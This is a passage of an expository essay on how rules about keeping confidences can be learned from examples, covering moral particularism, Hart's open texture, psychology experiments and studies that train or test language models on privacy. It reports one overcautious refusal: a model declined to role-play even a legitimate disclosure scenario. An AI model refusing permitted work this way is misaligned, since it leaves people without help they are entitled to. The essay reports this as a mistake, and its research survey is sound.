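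Describing the feature better can often remove such reversals. Suppose the teacher replaces "danger" and "cannot help" with a single feature, "the disclosure averts danger". Case 4 then becomes identical to cases 1 to 3, because the friend can do nothing. Three features have eight combinations, and the seven cases now settle all of them if each feature has a fixed direction. The former husband is no longer a problem either, because giving him the address averts no danger. The eighth case becomes identical to case 5, so it needs no inference.

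The drawback is that the person who enters the features must decide whether a disclosure would avert danger, which was the hard part of the original question. A particularist can also find cases where averting danger doesn't count in favour of disclosure. Warning a hired killer that the police are waiting for him averts danger to him, but that is hardly a reason to warn him. Dancy makes a similar point about considerateness with the example of someone who wipes a torturer's brow.

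The argument shows that a list of exceptions comes without a guarantee, but not that a good list will often fail. The learning bound above doesn't guarantee an error-free rule either. For a customer service desk, a list that covers ordinary requests and sends strange ones to a supervisor may be good enough, provided the program can recognise the strange ones.

### Can a rule allow for reasons that change?

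Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) uses default logic to explain what reasons are and applies the account to Dancy's argument. A fact is a reason, on this account, when it triggers a default, and other facts can prevent the default from applying. In Dancy's example, "if it looks red, it is red" is a general default, and the drug removes it from consideration. The same appearance is therefore a reason in one case and not in another, although both cases have the same defaults. Similarly, the ASP rule that consent counts unless the employee obtained it by deception makes consent a reason in some cases and not in others. Holism is therefore compatible with general rules, and Dancy's argument still needs its third premise.

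*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) reports a similar reply by other philosophers, who point out that reasons may vary in ways that a finite set of principles can describe. Dancy answered that such principles would be "cosmic accidents". That may matter for a theory of what morality is, but it matters less to a company, which can use rules that work even if they work by accident.

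Mark Lance and Margaret Little treat "lying is wrong" as a true generalisation about privileged conditions, rather than trying to list its exceptions. If the players in a game are bluffing, lying has lost its usual significance, even if nobody listed bluffing as an exception beforehand. This seems close to how people use such rules, but it requires a skill that the programs in earlier sections don't have. A program can contain the condition `not ab(X)` without any clauses that define `ab`, but it will treat every case as normal until someone specifies when the conditions aren't privileged.

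Richard Holton's proposal is easier to program. His principle is that if an act is a lie "and that's it", it is wrong, meaning that no other principle supersedes this one given the facts. Default negation has much the same effect. But Holton also holds that no finite set of principles explains every moral truth, even though each truth has a principle that explains it. If he is right, a company could write a correct rule for any case it thought of and still never have a complete set.

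Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge object to the idea that any feature might matter morally. If there is no limit to what can be a reason, then shoelace colour seems as relevant to morality as pain, and Little wrote that shoelace colour or the day of the week could matter in the right story. Dancy tries to distinguish pain from such features by calling it a *default reason*, one that is "switched on" without needing any other feature to enable it, although some features can switch it off. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge (2007) reply that this distinction fails, because saying that deception defeats consent and saying that the absence of deception enables it are two ways of describing the same fact.

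McKeever and Ridge are right about the facts of a case, but the two descriptions can lead a program with incomplete records to different results, as the two rules about the unlisted caller did. They do accept a practical version of the distinction, which may be what a programmer needs when deciding what to assume about a fact nobody has checked.

They also argue that moral principles exist. People with good judgement can deal with a wide range of new situations, and McKeever and Ridge think this is possible only if a finite number of features can be reasons and a finite number of other features can affect those reasons in regular ways. If so, a learner has a finite set of features to look for. Mark Schroeder objects that people gain knowledge in other areas without relying on principles, and that the argument assumes too much about how far good judgement extends. This objection seems strong.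 Experienced supervisors do make mistakes about unfamiliar cases, so their success with familiar ones doesn't show that a complete set of rules exists.

Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, separates two particularist claims. One is that nobody can state in finite terms when a feature gives a reason, and the other is that nobody can state in finite terms how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. He argues that someone who makes both claims can no longer explain what it means for a feature to "count in favour" of an act. Hearing that danger counts in favour of telling the police would be little use to the employee with the file if there were no general account of either when it does so or what difference that makes.

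Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, defends a middle position on which some features change direction between cases and others never do. If danger may count either way and the other three factors keep their direction, the seven cases leave four of the 16 combinations open instead of two, and there are ten ways to judge them instead of three. The eighth case is one of the four. Ten is still far fewer than 2,048, so a designer who isn't sure about one factor can still keep the assumption for the others.

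### Hart on words that run out

Even with a complete list of exceptions, somebody would have to decide whether a case falls under one of them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Hart thought that every general rule has a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. The word "professional" is open-textured in the same way as "vehicle".

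He gave two reasons why better drafting can't remove the fringe. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't fully decided what they want in cases they never thought of. When the toy car appears, someone has to choose between quiet in the park and children's pleasure, a choice the people who wrote the ban had not made.

The second reason matters for learning from cases because the count of 2,048 assumed that each unseen combination already has a right label, which the teacher hasn't given yet. If Hart is right, the teacher may have no settled view until somebody asks. The label then makes the company's norm more definite rather than telling the program something that was already true of it.

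Open texture also affects the features. Suppose a client ticked a box three years ago agreeing to "share information with trusted partners", and an employee now wants to pass on the client's address. Someone has to tell the program, yes or no, whether the client consented. Two trainers who agree on the rule may enter different answers.

Dancy's reversals call for new features or exceptions, while Hart's doubtful cases need a decision about the features the program already has. Hart still considered rules useful, because most cases fall within the core. For example, when an employee reads one client's medical details to another for fun, the meaning of "client" is not in doubt.

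### How people learn rules from a few examples

People also learn rules from a few examples, and psychologists have tried to find out what learners add to the evidence. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) studied the difference between producing an outcome and allowing it. An *act-based* rule forbids only producing the outcome, while a *consequence-based* rule also forbids allowing it.

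*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post, describes a study in which participants saw examples of people breaking a rule and were then asked about other examples. The training examples had the form "X did A, which caused C". Participants extended the rule to other acts that caused similar outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent them. One example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough for participants to infer this act-based rule.

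Nichols and colleagues explain this with the *size principle*, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. If a rule forbids N kinds of conduct and each kind is equally likely to serve as an example, the probability of a particular series of n examples is (1/N)ⁿ. Suppose "don't disclose" forbids ten kinds of conduct, and "don't disclose or let anyone find out" forbids those ten and ten more. One example of a disclosure is twice as likely under the narrower rule, and three are eight times as likely. If the broader rule were right, a learner would expect to eventually see an example such as someone leaving a file open on a desk.

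This is almost the opposite of ILED, which learned from one unethical answer a rule that made every answer unethical. The participants preferred a narrow rule and didn't need a negative example to keep them from generalising too far. But the size principle depends on how the teacher picks the examples. If a manager describes only disclosures, because they make better stories, new staff may conclude that leaving a file open is fine.

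In the example above, a single case makes the narrow rule only twice as likely, which hardly seems enough to explain such a quick inference. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, consider two explanations for why people favour act-based rules from the start. People might be born with the bias, or they might have noticed that most of the rules they know are act-based and expect the next one to be similar. Ayars and Nichols call this expectation an *overhypothesis*, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

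They tested this by changing what participants learned first. In one study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based ones, and then a new rule. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome. In a second study, three consequence-based rules had more effect than one. In a third, people who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents too. These results show that experience can change the bias, which supports the second explanation, but they don't rule out that people are born with some of it.

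A new employee has expectations from the rules they learned elsewhere, while an ILP system starts with only what its designer wrote down. But the employee's expectations can be wrong for the job. A confidentiality policy usually forbids carelessness with files as well as deliberate disclosure, so someone who expects an act-based rule will misunderstand it.

People also have to decide about conduct that no rule mentions. Nichols argues in *Rational rules* that they learn a principle for this. Participants who had learned only prohibitions tended to conclude that everything else was permitted, and those who had learned only permissions tended to conclude that everything else was forbidden. Dyoub and colleagues wrote the first assumption into their program by hand. A teacher who gives only unethical examples may unintentionally lead people to the same assumption.

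People also treat disagreement as evidence. In several experiments, Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people use the degree of consensus about a moral claim to infer whether it holds for everyone or only relative to some group. If the trainers at a service desk were evenly split on whether staff may give a client's address to the client's sister, an employee might conclude that the rule depends on family or local custom. Given the trainers' answers as labels, ILASP might discard some of them as errors.

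These experiments examined what sort of rule people infer, and they used simple rules. None tested whether people can learn a default, two exceptions and an exception to one of the exceptions from seven cases. An easy test would be to give participants the seven confidentiality cases without explanation and ask about the other 11 combinations. Their answers would probably agree much more than the 2,048 possible sets of answers would suggest, because participants already know what consent and danger are. Testing what they learned from the labels alone would require replacing the four features with meaningless words.

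## Do language models learn when to keep a confidence?

People who learn a rule from examples already have concepts such as consent and danger, and in a sense so do language models. A large language model is a program trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, including privacy policies, ethics codes and advice columns. Nobody has to list features or write mode declarations before it can judge a case. But it can give a verdict without producing a rule that anyone could check.

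A teacher can show a language model example cases in two ways. The one that takes less computation is to put labelled cases in the prompt, which is the text the model receives, followed by a new case without a label. The model continues the pattern by labelling the new case. Its internal numbers, or weights, stay the same, so the next prompt has to include the examples again. The other way is to train the model on the cases, which changes its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, training makes the model more likely to produce answers that the teacher supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, another program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

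Suppose a prompt gives a model the seven confidentiality cases and asks about the eighth, where the client doesn't mind if his sister hears of his threat. If the model answers "permitted", it may be relying on case 5, where the client also consented, or on what its training text contained about consent. One way to tell which would be to reverse all seven labels and ask again. If the model still answers "permitted", the cases had little effect on its answer.

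### The five parts of a disclosure

Much of the research on language models and confidentiality uses Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*. On this view, sharing information is proper when it follows the norms of the context the information came from. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, describe a transfer by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the condition of transfer, which the theory calls the transmission principle. The opening confidentiality scenario is in the first column below, with two harmless variations beside it:

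| | Another client asks | The client asks | The courier asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | employee | employee | employee |
| Recipient | another client | the client herself | the courier |
| Subject | the client | the client | the client |
| Type of information | details of her order | her own file | her address |
| Condition of transfer | recipient must be authorised, but nobody checked | people may see their own records | the delivery requires it |
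| Proper? | no | yes | yes |

The subject is the same throughout, so knowing that something is client information isn't enough to decide a case. The scheme also covers recipients that XHAIL's confidentiality rule left out, such as journalists and former husbands. In the seven cases, consent and danger concern the condition of transfer, and "cannot help" describes the recipient.

The five parameters only describe a disclosure, so the norms must come from elsewhere. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of HIPAA, the American law on health records. HIPAA may limit who can see clinical records, but it doesn't necessarily specify which nurse in a clinic may see a particular patient's record.

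### Training on 729 invented cases

Lan and colleagues used GPT-4 to write their cases. They combined a setting, such as an email or a chat, with an area of life, such as healthcare or friendship, and one of three conditions: confidentiality (leave out what is unrelated to the task), proportionality (share no more than the task needs) or consent. GPT-4 turned the combinations into 795 outlines and then into full cases. Each case gives an assistant a task, such as booking an appointment, along with some facts the task requires and others the assistant should keep back. Of the 729 cases in the final set, 590 were for training, 66 for choosing the best version of the model and 73 for testing.

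GPT-4 also determined which facts were required and which were restricted. A model trained on these cases therefore learns GPT-4's norm, just as XHAIL learned the norm of whoever labelled its scenarios.

The score for an answer, called the reward, depends on keywords from those facts:

reward = (required keywords present / all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present / all restricted keywords)

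An answer that doesn't separate its reasoning from its final text in the prescribed format scores −1. Suppose a task has three required keywords and two restricted ones. Four possible answers would score as follows:

- all three required keywords and neither restricted one: 1
- all three required keywords and one restricted one: 0.5
- no keywords at all: 0
- all five keywords: 0

So an answer that refuses to share anything scores the same as one that reveals everything. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same task and compares each score with the group's average. For these four answers the average is 0.375, so the second becomes more likely even though it leaked something. Once most of the model's answers score 1, the same answer scores below average and becomes less likely.

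Keywords are a crude measure because they miss paraphrases. If the restricted keyword is "diabetes", an answer that mentions "her trouble with blood sugar" loses no points. Lan (2026) acknowledges that the reward is coarse in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, a dissertation that includes the same study, and suggests using a trained reward model or a language model as judge.

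The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each model left out every restricted keyword, included every required one, and did both:

| Model | Nothing restricted, before → after | Everything required, before → after | Both, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.5 → 59.4 | 35.9 → 43.7 | 4.7 → 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2 → 57.8 | 53.1 → 51.6 | 12.5 → 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9 → 75.0 | 62.5 → 67.2 | 29.7 → 48.4 |
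| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6 → 78.1 | 67.2 → 64.1 | 37.5 → 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 → 79.7 | 64.3 → 79.7 | 38.1 → 62.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.8 → 89.1 | 67.3 → 82.8 | 24.5 → 73.4 |

Every model got much better at withholding information, and most also included more of what the task required. The comparison may be slightly unfair, though, because these percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 64, not 73, except those for the untrained Llama and Mistral, which fit 42 and 49. Lan and colleagues may have left out some answers, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

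None of the three conditions concerns danger. The format could represent an exception for danger, because the same fact can be restricted in one case and required in another. For example, a client's threat would be restricted when a friend asks about it and required in a message to the police. A model would need pairs of cases like this to learn the exception, but the recipe includes no instruction for GPT-4 to write them.

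### Leakage and usefulness on PrivacyLens

The more convincing test used PrivacyLens, an existing benchmark with norms taken from earlier literature and crowdworkers. The model acts as an assistant with access to tools and a long history of messages, and carries out a user's request. A classifier then checks whether the final action contains sensitive information, and a language model rates the action's helpfulness from 0 to 3. Since an assistant could avoid every leak by doing nothing, the benchmark also has an adjusted leakage rate, which counts only answers rated 2 or 3.

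Lan and colleagues compared the original models with two remedies. One was a prompt that told the model to go through the personal facts before answering and decide whether sharing each was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. The other was the training described above, which they tried only on the smaller models:

| Model | Adjusted leakage (%): original / prompt / training | Helpfulness: original / prompt / training |
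|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1 / 46.6 / 29.6 | 1.78 / 1.17 / 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4 / 45.7 / 33.9 | 1.99 / 2.13 / 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.9 / 31.5 / 29.4 | 1.05 / 1.29 / 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.2 / 44.4 / 34.4 | 2.37 / 2.27 / 2.30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.9 / 25.4 / – | 2.49 / 2.69 / – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.2 / 26.9 / – | 2.84 / 2.72 / – |

Training helped more than the prompt and reduced helpfulness little or not at all. The improvement carried over from short invented cases to longer tasks with a different way of detecting leaks, which suggests that the models learned more than just avoiding certain keywords. But about three in ten helpful answers still leaked something, which would be far too many for a customer service desk. Lan and colleagues didn't compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method that might have worked as well with the same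 cases.

When the penalty for leaks in Qwen2.5-7B's two-part reward was cut to a quarter of its original size, the model's overall leakage rate on PrivacyLens rose from 33.7% to 38.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 2.08 to 2.12. A company can apparently make its assistant modestly more discreet by penalizing leaks more heavily, with a small loss of helpfulness.

The rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro are from 2025, and both models are now several generations old. The rates are still useful for comparing a model with and without the prompt.

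### A real need and the wrong recipient

In case 4 the danger was real, but the employee told a friend who could do nothing about it. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, studied a closely related mistake. They had two language models play people in a text conversation, one of whom had a private fact that the other wanted. Their scenarios fall into four types:

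| Type | Is the information needed? | Who asks? | Proper response |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | no | someone with no relevant role | withhold |
| II | no | someone who handles such information in another job | withhold |
| III | yes | the wrong person | withhold |
| IV | yes | the right person | share |

For example, a student on an online course is due a refund, and the billing office needs her bank details. If the responsible member of the billing staff asks for them, this is Type IV. If a fellow student asks, it is Type III.

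With Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles, the holder withheld the information in every Type I conversation and shared it in every Type IV one. It disclosed the information more often in Type III than in Type II. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4-Maverick had the same weakness. They shared the information with the right person every time but also leaked it to the wrong one. Ebead and colleagues tried three wordings of the refund scenario, and the holder disclosed the bank details to the fellow student with all three.

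In terms of defeasible rules, the holders applied the exception ("share it if a real process needs it") but often missed the exception to the exception ("unless this person isn't part of the process"). FOLD learned a rule with this structure from seven cases, but someone had already entered "cannot help" as a feature. In these conversations, the holder had to notice it while the other person tried to obscure it.

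The holder's character mattered too. In one conversation, a man exchanging weather data was asked a vague question about future payments. A trusting version of him gave his account number, while a sceptical version replied that he wasn't taking part for money. But sceptical holders sometimes also refused people who were entitled to the information. In another conversation, the holder was told to weigh up his options and choose the one that best served his goal. He considered asking why an irrigation consultant wanted his tax number, then decided it was quicker to hand it over.

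The models were playing characters, so it is hard to know how much this reveals about real assistants. A model whose character falls for a trick may just be playing a trusting person well. Ebead and colleagues point out that the activities also differed between the four types, so the recipient's role may not be the only cause of the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to play the characters at all, even when a university worker needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend. It described the setup as an attempt to trick someone into giving up personal information. This is the opposite mistake, because the model followed the default of withholding information when the exception plainly applied.

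### Training against someone who wants the secret

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained models to protect the person they work for, called the principal. In a typical scenario, an agent must negotiate a lease for a tenant without revealing the tenant's maximum budget to the landlord. The full set of scenarios has 10,298 samples, some about keeping secrets and some about resisting manipulation.

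For secrets, they replaced keywords with an opponent. After the agent replies, another language model, which has no access to the private facts, reads the conversation and tries to reconstruct them. A judge then gives each fact a score sᵢ from 0 to 1 for how well the opponent could recover it, and each fact has a weight wᵢ from 1 to 3 for how harmful its disclosure would be:

leakage L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

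The reward is U − 0.5L, where U measures progress on the task and L measures leakage, both from 0 to 1. The agent would lose points for saying "She couldn't stretch much beyond what you're asking" because the landlord can work out the budget from it, even though it contains no figure. An agent that finishes the job and leaks everything scores 0.5, and one that achieves nothing and leaks nothing scores 0, so this reward is less favorable to silence than Lan and colleagues' was.

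| Model | Leakage (%) | Task progress (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before → after training | 57.7 → 19.0 | 52.5 → 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before → after training | 37.0 → 5.6 | 58.1 → 62.8 |
| Marin-8B, before → after training | 56.6 → 13.0 | 51.5 → 62.5 |
| GPT-5.5, no special training | 19.3 | 65.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no special training | 11.3 | 65.8 |

These percentages measure how much harmful information an opponent could recover, so they aren't comparable to the PrivacyLens rates. They do show that much larger and newer models still leak. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 revealed the user's budget and lease constraints. A prompt about loyalty lowered GPT-5.5's leakage to 16.3% but slightly raised Claude Opus 4.8's, to 12.5%.

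The opponent's attempt to reconstruct the facts seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues left it out and had the judge compare replies directly with the list of secrets, leakage after training was 22.6 percentage points higher than when it was included. The trained models kept more than 80% of their improvement against an opponent they hadn't trained with. Most of the remaining leaks came from saying too much, as when an agent supported a legitimate request with a private fact nobody had asked for. Human reviewers checked replies that a judge had flagged and found no sign that the models had learned to lie instead. False or misleading statements occurred in at most 3.1% of replies, at similar rates before and after training.

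Huang and colleagues deliberately left out facts that the principal has to disclose, such as earlier visa refusals in an immigration application. They acknowledge that such facts need a separate test set. The training therefore teaches an agent to keep secrets when secrecy is allowed. It is still unknown how the same agent would behave when the law requires disclosure, or when the secret is a threat to kill someone.

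### Can models reason with defaults at all?

These failures may occur because language models are bad at rules with exceptions in general. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with *generics*, which are statements such as "birds fly" that allow exceptions without listing them. "Employees keep client details private" is also a generic. In the simplest pattern, birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so one may infer that Tweety flies. In another, Tweety is a penguin and penguins don't fly, so the more specific statement should override the general one.

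The best models on the 15 uncontroversial patterns were Claude 3 Opus, which gave the accepted answer 96.5% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did so 96.0% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Including examples in the prompt raised the score of one version of GPT-4o by 16 points but lowered Claude 3 Opus's by 7.

Asking models to reason step by step often made them less accurate. Among the 18 models that scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by an average of 11.14 points. Three older models account for more than half of the total loss, with drops of 33 to 42 points each, and the other 15 lost about 5.6 points on average. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers from three models. In some, the model treated an exception as proof that the general statement was false, and in others it rejected a reasonable conclusion because it didn't follow with certainty.

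They also asked whether the conclusion about Tweety follows *deductively*. It doesn't, because "birds fly" allows exceptions, but on average only 25% of answers were right. When the premise was "all birds fly", about 75% of answers correctly accepted the conclusion. So many models either failed to distinguish a generic from a statement about every case or just tended to say yes. A model that takes "employees keep client details private" to cover every case will treat the client's consent as a contradiction rather than an exception.

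The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested newer models with conversations that introduce facts one at a time. The test set has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions. A program computes the right answer after each new fact by following the rules through a graph. The conversations give their subjects invented names such as "Kitylu", so a model can't rely on remembered facts, such as that penguins don't fly.

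On questions about whether a default conclusion still held, GPT-5.1 got 64% of the easier ones right and 55% of the harder ones, where the answer could be yes, no or unknown. It did better when properties passed down a hierarchy, as from birds to sparrows, scoring 93% and 97% on two easy sets and 71% and 80% on the hard ones. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 53% across all the tests. Qwen3-32B averaged 71% without step-by-step reasoning and ranked among the top three with it, so the loss that Kirkpatrick and Sterken found doesn't seem to occur in models trained to reason step by step.

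Sadhu and colleagues focused mainly on confirmation bias. For turns where a model already held a conclusion, they compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the conclusion with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. Nearly all the models were less accurate when the fact defeated the conclusion. Several identified the new fact as weakening the conclusion but still didn't withdraw it. A model like that might judge a disclosure wrong, be told that the client had consented, identify the consent as counting against its verdict, and still repeat the verdict. The ASP program for disclosure d1 withdraws its conclusion as soon as someone adds the client's consent as a fact.

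"Confirmation bias" may be too specific a name for this gap. A model that always repeated its last answer would show the same gap, because it would be right whenever the new fact supported its belief and wrong whenever the fact defeated it.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) probably has the hardest of these tests, with 1,440 problems in a formal system where arguments can rebut or undercut one another and some reasons outrank others. In some of the 12 tasks, the model has to work out which conclusions stand, or which would change after an update. In others it has to change the theory, for example by adding priorities that produce a given result. This is much like deciding whether the danger rule outranks the court's seal on a client's file. A program runs each proposed change and checks whether it has the required effect.

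Of the 18 models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completely solved 45.0% of the problems, Qwen3.8-27B 39.2% and GPT-OSS-120B 29.0%. Success fell as the problems gained longer chains and more interacting arguments. DeepSeek solved 57.5% on the first five levels and 35.0% on the last five. Reasoning before answering generally helped on these problems, and raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 14.4% to 27.3%.

Deveci and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, using the checking program to provide rewards. The share of new problems it solved rose from 20.4% to 53.3%, including kinds and levels absent from its training. The gains were largest on tasks that involve changing a theory, and only some carried over to other benchmarks. Models can evidently get much better at handling exceptions when a program can check every answer. No such program exists for real disclosures, because the right answer depends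 on norms that people have to supply.

All three benchmarks also state the general rules in the prompt. FOLD and the ABA learners find the exception from labelled cases, but none of the benchmarks tests whether a language model can do the same.

### Leaving the verdict to explicit rules

Language models handle ordinary text well but exceptions less reliably, so several researchers have used a model to read the text and a rule-based program to make the judgment. The monitor for customer service chats divided the work similarly, but its translator could handle only simple sentences.

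Thornton and colleagues put a rule-based gate between a language model and a clinic's documents. Each document is labeled with its sensitivity level and the roles that may read it. For a sensitive document, the gate also requires that the person asking be assigned to the patient. The gate denies access whenever it can't establish that access is allowed, as in the first of the two rules for the caller with no record. The model receives only documents that pass, so it can't leak the others.

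The gate followed its policy exactly on 2,520 combinations of person and document, but the labels were a weak point. When language models wrote them instead of people, the policy got worse in all seven configurations that Thornton and colleagues tried. The models assigned the right level of sensitivity to between 78% and 86% of the documents, but in the worst configuration they reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23%. This gap makes sense because a letter's text shows whether it contains a diagnosis, but not who the clinic has decided may read it. Matching a list exactly is also a strict test, since someone else might reasonably have chosen a different one. Even when the models labelled the same documents five times with the same instructions, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, depending on the configuration.

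Thornton and colleagues also used 214 disclosures from court cases about HIPAA. The most accurate configuration was right on 87.8% of them overall, but it permitted 11 of the 20 that the law prohibits, so it did slightly worse than a coin toss on the cases where a mistake breaks the law.

Access through the gate doesn't depend on the wording of a request, so people like the fellow student who asks for bank details can't widen their access by telling a story. But a nurse who explains that a patient is in danger also can't get access until somebody assigns her to that patient. If the policy's writers want an exception for emergencies, they have to provide a quick way to make such assignments.

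Horner and colleagues use language models at an earlier stage, to translate legal text into defeasible deontic logic. If a model made the mistake described earlier and listed the absence of consent as a condition of a confidentiality rule, the translation would look careful, but the rule would give no protection in the ordinary case, where nobody has recorded anything about consent.

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues use language models to extract factors from cases written in ordinary prose, then apply abstract argumentation to those factors to reach an outcome. Nobody has to enter the features by hand, but a model can omit one, just as a teacher can. If it omits "cannot help" from a new case that is otherwise like case 5, the program again forbids a disclosure that the client agreed to. A person checking the extracted factors might well miss the mistake, because the omitted fact has no bearing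 on whether the employee acted properly.

### Cases as a statement of the norm

Lan and colleagues' 729 cases can be seen as a policy written without general rules. A company could keep its own collection, and supervisors could add a case whenever they settled a difficult question. They could also read, debate and correct the existing cases. The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review does something similar when it publishes opinions on particular facts.

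A company can read its training cases without being able to see what a model learned from them. With XHAIL, anyone could see that the competitor rule had no exception for safety warnings, but the company would have to find that gap in a language model by asking it about a safety warning. Correcting the cases also has no effect until someone retrains the model. Lan recognises that privacy norms change over time and that organisations want their own policies, and suggests regularly updating the lists of required and restricted facts with as little retraining as possible. Instructions in the prompt are easier to change, but on PrivacyLens they reduced leakage less than training did.

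A collection can also leave out a whole subject. For example, none of the studies in this section tests whether a model will disparage a competitor. The other half of Huang and colleagues' work comes closest. In it, an agent has to choose between options, including products, while someone gives it fabricated endorsements and other misleading claims. GPT-5.5 chose correctly 84% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 88% of the time. This measures whether an agent is misled by such claims, not whether it would make them itself to win a sale.

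A direct test would be easy to build from the salesperson's scenario. A customer could ask a shop's assistant about a rival's heater, and the prompt could give the assistant one of three facts: a measured difference in the casing, a vague report of "substandard materials", or a recall because the heater catches fire. Half the prompts could also contain a company policy against speaking ill of competitors. The main interest would be in how the assistant responds when the prompt contains both the policy and the recall.
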